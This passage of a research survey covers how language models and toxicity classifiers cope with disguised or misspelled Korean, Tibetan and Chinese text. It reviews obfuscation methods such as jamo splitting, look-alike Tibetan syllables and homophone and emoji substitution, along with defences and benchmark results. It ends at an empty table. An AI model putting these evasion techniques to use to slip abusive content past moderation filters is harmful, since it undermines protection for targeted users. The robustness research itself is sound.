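$$\text{code}=44032+(\text{initial}\times 21+\text{vowel})\times 28+\text{final}.$$

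In 한, the initial is number 18, the vowel 0 and the final 4, which gives 44032 + (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 54620. A program can also reverse the calculation. Subtracting 44032 from 54620 leaves 10588. Dividing this by 588 (21 × 28) gives the initial, 18, with a remainder of 4. Dividing the remainder by 28 gives the vowel, 0, and leaves the final, 4.

The rule makes related syllables easy to find. Removing the final consonant from 한 gives 하, number 54616, and changing the vowel to ㅓ (*eo*) gives 헌, number 54732. Finding the components of a Chinese character instead requires a compiled table.

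Large language models do not reliably use this structure. *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of English and Korean puzzles, includes a task that requires shifting each jamo of a syllable by a set number of places. When the jamo were already separated, 11 of 12 models were right at least 95% of the time. Accuracy fell for all 12 when they also had to split the syllables first or put them back together afterwards. The models could evidently follow the shifting rule but had difficulty converting between syllables and letters.

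### Typing errors inside a syllable

Koreans type one letter (jamo) at a time, so a slip can produce a different syllable or leave stray letters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives examples with 감기 (*gamgi*, "a cold"). Hitting a neighbouring key turns it into 검기, and leaving out the first syllable's final consonant turns it into 가기, which could mean "going". Typing the letters in the wrong order produces ㄱㅁㅏ기, in which the first syllable is split into separate letters.

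They made such changes in 35,030 four-choice exam questions, altering between 5% and 25% of the syllables and leaving the answer choices untouched. They tested four models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. At the 25% rate, the most harmful kind of error lowered accuracy by 10.0 percentage points for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean and English model, and by 7.0 for the multilingual Qwen3-4B. Errors inside syllables did more harm than missing spaces, both in these models and in two larger ones, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

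Missing spaces, the most common error, had almost no effect on any model. In a Korean collection of real input errors, they occurred in 43.5% of the keyboard errors, compared with 39.5% for replaced letters and 3.9% for letters in the wrong order. Scrambled letters, which are among the most harmful errors, are rare, so an ordinary user would see a smaller drop in accuracy than in the worst results.

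Correcting the questions first with KoGEC, a Korean grammar and spelling corrector, lowered the accuracy of all four models on questions with replaced letters. In one heavily altered question about accounting information, KoGEC dropped the word "accounting" and produced a fluent question about information in general. Like Pycorrector in Chinese, KoGEC was designed for ordinary mistakes and handled unfamiliar ones badly.

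Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did raise their scores. But it raised them on clean questions too, and often by more. These are the accuracies for questions with letters in the wrong order, averaged over the five rates:

| Model | Direct answer: clean | Direct answer: altered | With reasoning: clean | With reasoning: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 41.9% | 38.4% | 45.2% | 41.1% |
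| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 47.2% | 41.4% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5% | 46.2% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 46.4% | 53.7% | 47.5% |

Reasoning improves these models' exam scores, but it reduced the loss from typing errors only for the larger EXAONE model. With reasoning, the loss grew from 3.3 to 5.0 points for A.X-3.1-Light, and it also grew for Qwen3-4B and the smaller EXAONE model.

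Lee and Lee also trained a simple classifier to recognise altered questions from a model's internal values, so that the model reasons only when it probably needs to. This shortened the output by about 37% on average compared with reasoning every time and kept much of the gain on altered questions. Neither method changes how the model represents a misspelled syllable.

### Building syllables from jamo

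A model can instead receive the jamo directly. In *KOMBO*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) pretrained a BERT-style model that assembles each syllable from its letters, following the principles in the 15th-century book that introduced Hangul.

The program splits every syllable into an initial, a vowel and a final, with an empty marker if there is no final. A small network first adds some context from the neighbouring letters. If $h_I$, $h_V$ and $h_F$ are the resulting vectors for the three positions, the model computes

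$$h_{IV}=h_I+h_V,\qquad h_C=\text{AvgPool}\big(\text{Conv}([h_{IV};h_F])\big).$$

It adds the vectors of the initial consonant and the vowel, stacks the result above the final consonant's vector, and combines the two into one vector for the syllable using a convolution and an average. The main layers then process one vector per syllable, as in an ordinary model. During pretraining, the program hides all three letters of a syllable together, so the model has to learn how they combine.

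Kim and colleagues compared KOMBO with BERT models that they pretrained on the same 6.2 GB of Korean text but with other kinds of input. The table shows accuracy on inference between sentences, first on clean text and then with 40% typing errors of a single kind. "Sub-words" are frequent strings of syllables, and the morpheme-aware version first divides words into meaningful parts.

| Input | Clean | Added letters | Replaced letters | Swapped letters | Missing letters |
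|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jamo | 64.73 | 60.54 | 61.36 | 51.31 | 51.29 |
| Syllables | 72.59 | 66.91 | 64.57 | 54.79 | 54.71 |
| Sub-words | 73.32 | 63.43 | 61.83 | 54.83 | 55.46 |
| Morpheme-aware sub-words | 73.76 | 64.63 | 62.07 | 54.36 | 54.86 |
| KOMBO | 73.77 | 67.73 | 68.06 | 54.54 | 54.94 |

KOMBO matches the best model on clean text and beats it by six points when letters are replaced. This fits its design, because when 감 is changed to 검, two of the three letters stay the same and still contribute their usual vectors. A version that takes in separate jamo without assembling them loses nine points on clean text, so separating the jamo is not enough.

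KOMBO has no advantage when letters are swapped or deleted. All five models then score between 51 and 56, so these errors may remove information that no choice of input can recover. Part of KOMBO's advantage elsewhere comes from avoiding long tokens. When letters are added, an ordinary model that receives whole syllables scores 66.91, less than a point behind KOMBO and more than two points ahead of either sub-word model. Su and colleagues had found a similar effect in RoCBert, where grouping Latin letters into fragments made attacks much more successful.

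### Offensive Korean and the choice of layers

Korean also offers many ways to disguise a word deliberately. In *Don't be a Fool*, Yu, Choi and Kim (2024) describe three that people use in abusive comments. Applied to the harmless word 한국어, they look like this:

- inserting symbols, spaces or the letters Koreans use for laughter, as in 한ㅋㅋ국어
- copying a letter into a neighbouring block, as in 한구거, which a reader would pronounce the same way
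- breaking up a block, as in ㅎㅏㄴ국어

Such changes can split a familiar token into several others or turn it into an "unknown" token. Yu and colleagues wanted a classifier to cope with this without training on altered examples, and changed only the vector on which it bases its decision. BERT places a marker at the beginning of each text, and a classifier normally uses the marker's vector from the last layer, $h_N$. In what they call first-last pooling, the classifier instead uses

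$$h=h_1+h_N,$$

where $h_1$ is the marker's vector from the first layer. The early layers should contain more information about the individual tokens, and the last layer more about whether the text is offensive. In max pooling, the classifier takes the largest value from any layer at each position of the vector.

They fine-tuned the models on unaltered comments and then altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the words in the test comments. These are the F1 scores for two Korean BERT models, one pretrained on clean text and the other on online comments:

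| Model | Unaltered | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining | 78.64 | 75.19 | 67.96 | 62.44 |
| Clean pretraining, first-last pooling | 79.21 | 77.02 | 71.21 | 65.49 |
| Pretraining on comments | 79.64 | 77.17 | 71.33 | 66.96 |
| Pretraining on comments, max pooling | 80.23 | 77.57 | 73.64 | 71.06 |

Averaged over the three rates, first-last pooling raised the first model's score from 68.52 to 71.24 without adding trainable parameters. This is close to the 71.82 that the second model achieved through pretraining on comments. Max pooling raised the second model's average to 74.08, so pooling and pretraining on comments also work together.

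The reason for the improvement is less clear. Yu and colleagues tried a weighted average of all the layers that initially favoured those near the beginning and end, but it did slightly worse than the last layer alone. They conclude that some of the middle layers are harmful. The benefit also depends on the model. DeBERTaV3, a newer design, gained only 0.15 points from first-last pooling. The program chose its changes without querying the classifier, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

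### KOTOX and training on altered Korean

Training on altered examples had a much larger effect. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, studied disguised reviews on sites such as Google Maps and Agoda and turned the patterns into a program. They then applied it to 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences to create a dataset called KOTOX. The program makes five kinds of change:

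| What changes | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 한국인 여러분 → 헌쿡인 열어분 ("all you Koreans") | Similar-sounding letters replace some of the originals, and one consonant moves to the block before it |
| Shape | 멍멍이 귀엽다 → 댕댕이 커엽다 ("the doggy is cute") | 댕 looks like 멍, and 커 looks like 귀 |
| Script | 공부 망했어요 → Gongbu mang했어요 ("my studying went badly") | Latin letters spell out part of the sentence |
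| Order | 오랜만에 외국여행 → 오만랜에 외여국행 ("a trip abroad after a long time") | Syllables change places |
| Symbols | Hearts, brackets or emoji among the words | The words themselves stay the same |

Each sentence contains two, three or four kinds of change. To check that people can still understand the results, three native speakers tried to restore 500 altered texts. Unlike Argot's readers, they did not see the originals. Their versions averaged 82.1 on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 scored 36.3 after training on KOTOX, and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 52.6 with five examples in the prompt.

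Recognising toxic sentences is easier than restoring them. The table shows F1 scores for two toxicity classifiers, one based on the multilingual model XLM-R and the other on RoBERTa.

| Fine-tuned on | XLM-R, plain | XLM-R, altered | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Korean from this dataset | 79.28 | 56.80 | 33.29 | 33.61 |
| Plain sentences | 95.06 | 53.66 | 91.86 | 69.98 |
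| Altered sentences | 96.30 | 89.57 | 92.02 | 84.97 |
| Both | 96.16 | 88.13 | 92.68 | 86.94 |

Fine-tuning on plain sentences made XLM-R excellent on plain text but slightly worsened its performance on altered text, which was little better than guessing. Fine-tuning on altered sentences instead gave it a score 36 points higher on altered text, and did not lower either model's score on plain text. One reason may be that the altered collection has three versions of every pair and so offers more variety. Neutral sentences were altered along with the toxic ones, so the classifier could not succeed by flagging all altered text as toxic.

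The same program altered the training and test sentences, so these results do not show how a classifier would handle new disguises. Lee and colleagues collected 144 real disguised reviews but used them only to test restoration. chrF scores fell from 36.3 on KOTOX to 22.0 on the reviews for Qwen2.5, and from 34.4 to 29.4 and from 40.0 to 30.6 for two Korean models. A second measure, which uses a language model to compare meanings, gave the Korean models higher scores on the reviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Training on KOTOX raised all three models' scores on the real reviews by both measures. TextShield's repair model also did worse on real disguises.

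### Tibetan syllables that look alike

Tibetan has 30 consonant letters and four vowel signs. The letters of a syllable can stand beside or on top of one another, and a small dot separates syllables. Many consonants look alike, so changing one letter often produces a syllable that is hard to tell from the original. A program can alter a letter, a syllable or a whole word.

*Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024), the first of two studies by a team at Minzu University of China and Tibet University, replaced syllables with others that have similar vectors. This greatly reduced the accuracy of six classifiers based on CINO, a model for China's minority languages. But syllables with similar vectors don't necessarily look alike, so a reader may see a different word.

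Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024), in *TSCheater*, therefore chose replacements by appearance. They drew 18,833 Tibetan syllables as pictures of equal size and compared every pair pixel by pixel. If $T_p$ and $I_p$ are the brightness of pixel $p$ in the two pictures, each measured from its picture's average, the similarity is

$$R=\frac{\sum_p T_p I_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p T_p^2\;\sum_p I_p^2}}.$$

Identical pictures score 1, and the program allows replacements that score above 0.8. It then decides which syllables to replace first, as PWWS does. Because the comparison depends on pixel positions, it can miss similar syllables whose shared letters have shifted sideways, much as ChineseBERT's glyph layer can miss a component that has moved.

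On news titles, TSCheater lowered the accuracy of the base version of CINO by 56 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 letter changes per text. TSTricker, which takes its replacement syllables from a language model, lowered it by 54 points but made an average of 5.3 changes. On sentiment, TSTricker lowered accuracy by 47 points, compared with 44 for TSCheater, but made nearly twice as many changes.

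The methods differed more clearly in human ratings. Cao and colleagues had annotators rate altered texts from 1 to 5, and kept those rated 4 or 5 for a test set called AdvTS. Of its 345 news titles, 226 came from TSCheater and 30 from TSTricker. Of its 248 sentiment texts, 151 came from TSCheater and 19 from TSTricker. It was evidently easier to make a classifier err than to produce text that readers would accept, as Liu and colleagues had also found with synonyms in Chinese.

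The three versions of CINO scored between 48% and 54% on the altered titles and between 61% and 63% on the sentiment texts, which have only two possible answers. The large version did best on titles and worst on sentiment, so using a larger model did not reliably protect against the alterations. The altered texts had been used to fool a different model, Tibetan-BERT, so a search directed at CINO itself would probably find more harmful ones.

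Cao and colleagues expect their method to work for other scripts in which vowel signs attach to consonants. They give examples from Hindi and Bengali but report no tests in either language. In Hindi, for instance, दिन (*din*, "day") and दीन (*dīn*, "poor") differ only in the vowel sign. Cao and colleagues' picture database would be a natural starting point for a defence, because it holds the same kind of information as the similarity graphs that AdvGraph and RoChBert used for Chinese.

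### Translating from pictures of text

Every defence so far needs either a person to decide which characters are similar or examples from which a model can learn this. A model that receives text as a picture can detect that two characters look alike without either. ChineseBERT also used pictures, but it could largely ignore them and use its character vectors instead, whereas a model whose only input is the picture has to rely on it.

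In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky and colleagues (2021) built a translation model that renders the source sentence as an image and processes the image instead of tokens. Across seven language pairs, it matched or came close to ordinary models on clean text. It held up better against several kinds of alteration, including look-alike characters and reordered letters. They suggest that training on altered text and varied fonts would probably improve it further.

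### How PIXEL reads text

PIXEL, which Rust and colleagues introduced in *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), applies the idea to a general model that developers can fine-tune, like BERT. It has no vocabulary, and its pretraining works as follows:

1. A program draws the text on a blank strip, including joined letters and text that runs from right to left.
2. It cuts the strip into as many as 529 squares, or patches, of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
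3. It hides some of the patches, and an encoder turns the visible ones into vectors that reflect their context.
4. A decoder tries to redraw the hidden patches pixel by pixel.

PIXEL learns by redrawing hidden parts of images of text, much as some other language models learn by guessing hidden words. To fine-tune it for classification, developers attach a classifier to the encoder, and the model no longer has to redraw anything.

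When 此 replaces 比, only a few strokes change in the image patch that PIXEL receives. Homophones such as 不 and 部 can look completely different, so image input should help with only some Chinese substitutions. It may be more useful in Korean, where letters record sounds and many syllables that sound alike therefore also look alike. For example, 국 (*guk*) and 쿡 (*kuk*) differ by one short stroke.

In the original design, the same word could fall across the patches slightly differently each time, so the model had to learn many nearly identical pictures. In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) drew exactly two characters in each patch. This improved results on whole sentences and allowed a model with 22 million parameters to match the original, which had 86 million.

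### Robust to typing errors, but hard to train

The clearest test of PIXEL against typing errors covers only English. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on clean text, then tested them on text with simulated keyboard errors. At an error rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on film reviews and 23.7% on inference between sentences, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. The errors also broke words into smaller tokens, which made BERT's input almost 30% longer, but they hardly changed the number of patches in PIXEL's input.

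In the same paper's other experiments, however, PIXEL was less accurate than BERT on clean text. It scored about 86% on film reviews, compared with 92% for BERT, and about 62% on inference, compared with 77%. If these figures also apply to the test with errors, PIXEL would be roughly nine points ahead of BERT on heavily misspelled reviews and about level with it on heavily misspelled inference texts. BERT would be better at both tasks on text with few errors.

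PIXEL is also much harder to fine-tune than BERT. When Tang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, from 0.00004 to 0.00005, PIXEL's successful runs fell from nine out of ten to none. BERT succeeded every time at both settings. In longer runs that worked, PIXEL typically needed 21 passes through the training data to reach its best result, and BERT needed three. Redrawing pixels apparently teaches a model less about meaning than guessing words does, so the model has to learn more during fine-tuning. *Pixology* (2024) also noted that pixel models did not outperform ordinary single-language models on most tasks.

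Tang and colleagues then tested whether a skill learned in English carries over to languages the model was not fine-tuned on. The task was to decide whether two sentences that share many words have the same meaning.

| Model | Pretraining | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English text | 52.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| PIXEL | Pictures of English text | 64.7% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
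| PIXEL-M4 | Pictures of text in four languages, including Chinese | 68.9% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| XLM-R | Text in about 100 languages | 81.5% | 77.1% | 76.1% |

PIXEL did better than BERT in all three languages, although it was pretrained in English. It may only be comparing how much of the two images matches. On Chinese inference, where such a comparison helps less, it scored 33.5%, no better than random guessing among three answers. XLM-R, which was trained on ordinary text in all three languages, scored far higher than both pixel models.

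### Pixel models for Arabic, Indic and other scripts

PIXEL-M4, from *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025), was pretrained on English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz et al., October 2026) extended this to 16 languages, including Korean, Arabic, Persian, Hindi and Bengali. Its MPIXEL models are the first pixel language models pretrained on right-to-left scripts.

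MPIXEL has to draw each kind of script differently. Drawing two characters per patch can separate an Indic vowel sign from its consonant, so MPIXEL keeps the two together. Chinese characters are wide, so each gets its own patch. Arabic letters join up and change shape with their position in the word. Cutting a word after every second letter would break the joins, so MPIXEL draws each Arabic word as a whole.

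Arabic should suit this approach well because some letters, such as ب (*b*), ت (*t*) and ث (*th*), have the same body and differ only in their dots. A misplaced dot changes few pixels, but an ordinary tokenizer receives a different letter and may divide the whole word differently. The MPIXEL results concern correctly written text, so they do not establish whether a pixel model copes better with wrong dots.

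The larger MPIXEL model averaged 64.4 on sorting sentences by topic in 77 languages, and XLM-R averaged 65.4, although XLM-R was trained on far more text. MPIXEL did better than XLM-R on languages unlike any in either model's pretraining, in every script tested. The reason is clearest for four scripts absent from both models' pretraining, including Tibetan and N'Ko, which is used for West African languages. XLM-R's vocabulary lacks most of their characters, so it receives a string of "unknown" tokens and performs close to chance, while MPIXEL receives images showing the characters' shapes. CANINE, which processes single characters without a fixed vocabulary, also coped with these scripts, so rendering text as images is not the only solution.

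Adding languages to pretraining mostly helped those languages and others in the same scripts. Neither adding languages nor using a larger model consistently improved results on scripts that were still missing from pretraining. Developers who want a pixel model to work well in Tibetan will probably have to include Tibetan in its pretraining.

### Which Chinese methods carry over

Adversarial training and contrastive pretraining on altered text should carry over most easily, because in any script they need only altered texts matched with originals or labels. KOTOX confirms this for adversarial training in Korean. Stickland and colleagues developed a multilingual version of contrastive pretraining in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022). It resembles RoCBert's method but uses real mistakes in several languages. They argue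 that mistakes in other languages may not resemble English ones, so methods that imitate English errors may be of limited use elsewhere. The Korean results support this, since errors inside a syllable have no direct equivalent in English.

Similarity graphs can also be used for these scripts, but each script needs a new one. In Korean, a program could compute many of the links from the Unicode formula by changing one of the three numbers at a time. In Tibetan, the links come from Cao and colleagues' pictures. Neither method would cover every disguise. For example, the formula would not link 멍 to 댕, because they look alike only as whole blocks and share only their final letter.

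Korean has little need for an equivalent of pinyin vectors and codes, because the letters in a Korean syllable show its pronunciation. KOMBO's vectors for these letters, called jamo, therefore represent both spelling and pronunciation.

Japanese is closer to Chinese in this respect. It combines Chinese characters (kanji) with syllable signs (kana). People usually type the sound of a word and choose the kanji from a list, so they may pick 箸 ("chopsticks") when they mean 橋 ("bridge"), both read *hashi*. Giving homophones the same code would hide this error from a model, as it does in Chinese. However, most kanji have more than one reading, so a program would first have to work out the right one from context, and the wrong kanji could mislead it. Hu and colleagues' simulated keyboard looks easier to adapt, since it only requires replacing the Chinese input program with a Japanese one.

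## Large language models tested on disguised Chinese, 2024 to 2026

Most of the defences for Chinese described so far protect small classifiers or BERT-style models. Large language models learn from far more text, including web pages where people play with characters, and users can ask them what a strange sentence means. Both might help them cope with disguised Chinese without special training. Tests published since 2024 suggest that larger and newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In the most careful test, from September 2026, the best model kept almost all of its correct decisions on altered text, but several others lost a third or more.

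### Homophones and emoji in ToxiCloakCN

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with 2,293 offensive and 2,289 harmless sentences from an existing collection of Chinese forum posts. Where possible, they chose harmless sentences that contained words from a list of offensive terms, so that a model could not tell the two groups apart just by spotting those words. They then made two altered versions of the sentences. In one, a program replaced the listed words and a random 30% of the characters with homophones. In the other, it replaced the listed words and 30% of the remaining words with emoji that matched them in meaning or sound.

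OpenAI's GPT-4o was tested without fine-tuning, and three smaller models were tested after fine-tuning on a different collection of offensive Chinese. The scores are macro F1 out of 100, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences.

| Model | Chinese prompt: original | Homophones | Emoji | English prompt: original | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.9 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 65.0 | 66.4 |
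| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 70.0 | 65.0 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.1 | 54.7 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 76.4 | 67.7 | 61.0 |

Every model did worse on the altered sentences. GPT-4o was well ahead on the original text, but with the Chinese prompt, homophones lowered its score by 15.8 points, putting it slightly behind the small Qwen model.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that Chinese instructions work better for Chinese text. This holds for the original sentences, but on homophones three of the four models scored higher with the English prompt. Changing only the language of the prompt shifted Mistral's homophone score by more than eight points, so a test with only one prompt may be a poor measure of which model is more robust.

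They also tried adding pinyin to the prompt and report that this made every model worse on homophones, but their scores fell in only four of the eight combinations of model and prompt language and rose in the other four. With pinyin alone, LLaMA and Mistral scored the same on original and altered sentences, as one would expect when the pronunciation stays the same. But those scores were only 61 to 64, so the models were more stable but less accurate on ordinary text. With the Chinese prompt, GPT-4o's pinyin-only score fell from 74.1 on original sentences to 66.5 on altered ones, which is hard to explain if the pinyin really was the same.

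It is uncertain how many of the altered sentences people could still understand. Xiao and colleagues chose a rate of 30% because higher rates made sentences unintelligible, but they had two readers explain only a few of them. GPT-4o called some of the altered sentences offensive for the wrong reason, so its scores may overstate how much it understood.

### Disguises that people wrote

Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, avoided artificial alterations by collecting 500 comments from RedNote, a Chinese social network. Their test set, PCR-ToxiCN, has 250 offensive and 250 harmless comments, and all of them replace words with something that sounds similar. The harmless ones contain jokes and typing errors, which makes the set a test of over-flagging as well as of missed harm. Examples of each type are:

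- another Chinese character, as in 我不李姐 for 我不理解 ("I don't understand"), where 李姐 means "Miss Li"
- Latin letters, as in 人见人eye for 人见人爱 ("everyone loves them"), because "eye" sounds like 爱 (*ài*)
- digits, as in 88 (*bā bā*) for 拜拜 ("bye-bye")
- a mixture, as in 1个鸡会 for 一个机会 ("a chance"), where 鸡 means "chicken"

Seven models classified the comments:

| Model | Offensive comments missed, of 250 | Harmless comments flagged, of 250 | F1 |
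|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 145 | 21 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 141 | 6 | 59.7 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 132 | 16 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 66.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | 67.0 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 67.2 |

The models missed between 42% and 58% of the offensive comments but flagged at most 15% of the harmless ones. The largest Qwen2.5 model missed 41 fewer offensive comments than the smallest, but it also flagged 17 more harmless ones, so part of the improvement came from flagging more comments overall.

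Substituted Chinese characters were much harder than Latin abbreviations. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 57.4 on the characters and 89.1 on the abbreviations. A Latin abbreviation stands out in a Chinese sentence, and the common ones probably occur often in training text. A substituted character can blend into a sentence that makes sense. One comment literally described a building as sheltered from the wind, but it sounded like an insult when read aloud. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B each analysed the literal meaning step by step and found nothing wrong.

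This example may explain why asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse. With such a prompt, the five models that do not normally reason before answering each missed 13 to 30 more offensive comments. Their reasoning covered the literal meaning in more detail but not the sound of the words. The two models trained to reason, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, scored best, but only by about a point.

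Adding toneless pinyin helped a little. GPT-4o found 16 more offensive comments but also flagged three more harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B found 14 more offensive comments and flagged two more harmless ones. GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments.

Guo and colleagues argue that the disguises in ToxiCloakCN differ from real ones because a program that matches toneless pinyin produces simple, predictable replacements. People also use words that sound only roughly alike, such as by swapping *n* and *l* as speakers of some dialects do, and they choose replacements that form a plausible sentence. Random replacement rarely produces a plausible sentence, as Hu and colleagues also found with typing errors.

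Some disguises change the number of syllables. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) describes 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which contain coded language. One reviewer wrote 报吃 (*bào chī*, literally "newspaper eat") for 不好吃 (*bù hǎo chī*, "not tasty"), because the first two syllables run together in fast speech. A list that matches characters one for one cannot recover the original phrase, which has three characters instead of two.

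PCR-ToxiCN has no undisguised versions of its comments, so it cannot show how many of the misses the disguise caused. Some of the comments might have been hard to classify in plain Chinese too.

### Restoring the intended word

A model can label a text correctly without understanding an altered word in it, and can also understand the word but still give a different label. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested understanding separately from labelling by asking models only to restore the original word. Their collection, HomoP-CN, has 365 popular replacements from Chinese social media, such as 蕉绿 ("banana-green") for 焦虑 ("anxiety"), both pronounced *jiāo lǜ*.

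A model might know a popular replacement like this from its training text. To find out, Ma and colleagues made four unfamiliar variants of each one. For 鸭梨 (*yā lí*, "pear"), which people write for 压力 (*yā lì*, "pressure"), the variants were:

| Change to 鸭梨 | Variant |
|---|---|
| One character replaced, same sound | 鸭黎 (*yā lí*) |
| Both characters replaced, same sound | 鸦黎 (*yā lí*) |
| One character replaced, different tone | 鸭莉 (*yā lì*) |
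| Both characters replaced, different tones | 讶利 (*yà lì*) |

The next table gives the percentage of words restored correctly. The last column shows the effect of putting the popular replacement in a sentence.

| Model | Popular replacement | One character changed, same sound | Average of the four variants | Popular replacement in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
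| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 29.3 |
| o3-mini | 62.2 | 42.2 | 37.3 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 89.6 |

The second column of scores is the clearest evidence of memorisation. The variant sounds exactly like the popular replacement, yet DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each lost about 20 points. They still restored many variants they are unlikely to have seen, so they must have worked some of them out. The two small models restored very few. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were also trained to reason before answering, so the results do not separate the effects of size and reasoning.

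All four models did better on meaningless replacements than on real words. This is consistent with the trouble GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had with the sheltered building. The models did worst when the replacement had fewer characters than the original, as in 酱紫 (*jiàng zǐ*) for 这样子 (*zhè yàng zi*, "like this"). Llama and Qwen restored none of these shortened replacements.

Context helped overall but sometimes led to new errors. When given a sentence for context, o3-mini restored 62 words that it had got wrong without one, but failed on 25 that it had got right. Another language model wrote the sentences, and people checked that they contained enough information to identify the word, so ordinary posts may help less. Adding pinyin to the context did not further improve any model's results. Worked examples helped, especially when they explained how a person would reason from the sound to the word.

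Some newer models still have difficulty restoring disguised text exactly. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 3,600 artificial messages disguised with homophones, look-alikes, split characters and extra symbols. The models had to recover a made-up web address from each message. The best model recovered 95.2% of the addresses exactly, and the worst recovered 35.2%. This is a severe test because one wrong letter makes the address useless, while a wrong character in a sentence may not matter.

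### SinoGlyphBench and its matched texts

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most careful of these tests because it compares every altered text with its original. It draws 980 texts from three collections, including PCR-ToxiCN and CNTP, which contains toxic sentences altered in shape, sound or meaning. A model must label each text as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too dependent on missing context to judge.

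Wang and colleagues altered the texts in two ways. Splitting turns 加 ("add") into its components, 力口. Cross-script substitution turns 加 into カロ, two Japanese katakana characters that look like those components.

In each text, annotators marked the words that determine the label, such as an insult or the name of the group it targets. A program then altered only these decisive words, only the rest of the text, or both. In a stricter set of 157 texts, the decisive words and the rest of the text have the same number of characters that the program can alter. If changes to the decisive words do more harm in this set, the reason cannot simply be that more characters were changed.

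Two human annotators saw 572 altered forms without any context and named the original character correctly in 99.13% of their 1,144 answers. This shows that the single characters are recoverable, but the test did not cover restoring whole sentences in which most characters had changed. Such sentences are probably slower to read, although the surrounding words also provide clues.

The labels are less certain than the characters. Before the team discussed disagreements, two annotators' labels for the 980 texts had a kappa score of 0.333, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The models chose the reference label for only about half of the original texts. Wang and colleagues therefore emphasise how many correct decisions a model keeps:

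$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{decisions correct both before and after the alteration}}{\text{decisions correct before the alteration}}.$$

This measure leaves out texts on which the model disagreed with the reference label from the start.

### What the alterations changed

In 176,916 paired comparisons, 12 models kept 75.7% of their correct decisions. The share of harmful texts that they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.3), and the share of other texts that they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7 points (3.4 to 6.1). The intervals allow for each text appearing in many comparisons.

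Models lost a quarter of their correct decisions, but overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because some answers also changed from wrong to right. The published results imply that, in 1,000 typical comparisons, a model was right about 503 times before the alteration. It kept 381 of these correct answers and lost 122, but also got 72 right that it had previously got wrong.

Many of these changes may therefore reflect unstable judgments on borderline texts. Some are switches between "hostile" and "abusive", which count as errors but would not let a harmful post through. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the models change their answers after a trivial edit, such as an extra space, which would have helped to separate this instability from the effect of the disguise. The increases in missed harm and over-flagging are better measures of the practical damage.

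| Part altered | Correct decisions kept | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive words only | 77.3% | 4.4 |
| Background only | 81.6% | 2.1 |
| Both | 68.3% | 8.5 |

Altering the decisive words did more harm than altering the background, and correcting for the share of characters changed hardly reduced the difference. Even when only the background was altered, the models lost 18.4% of their correct decisions. Over-flagging rose by almost the same amount, 5.1 points for altered decisive words and 4.8 for altered background. Strange characters may make a text look suspicious wherever they occur, which would be a problem for people who write playfully or make mistakes.

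Altering both the decisive words and the background raised missed harm by 12.5 points. The increases from altering each alone add up to only about 5.8 points, as calculated from the overall average. A model can apparently use intact background to work out an altered word, and it needs little background to recognize an intact insult, so altering both does the most damage.

### Differences between the models

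The averages combine models with very different results. This table shows the percentage of correct decisions that each model kept on the 157 texts when the program altered both parts and the prompt contained no warning. The two DeepSeek models do not accept images.

| Model | Text, split | Text, cross-script | Image, split | Image, cross-script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
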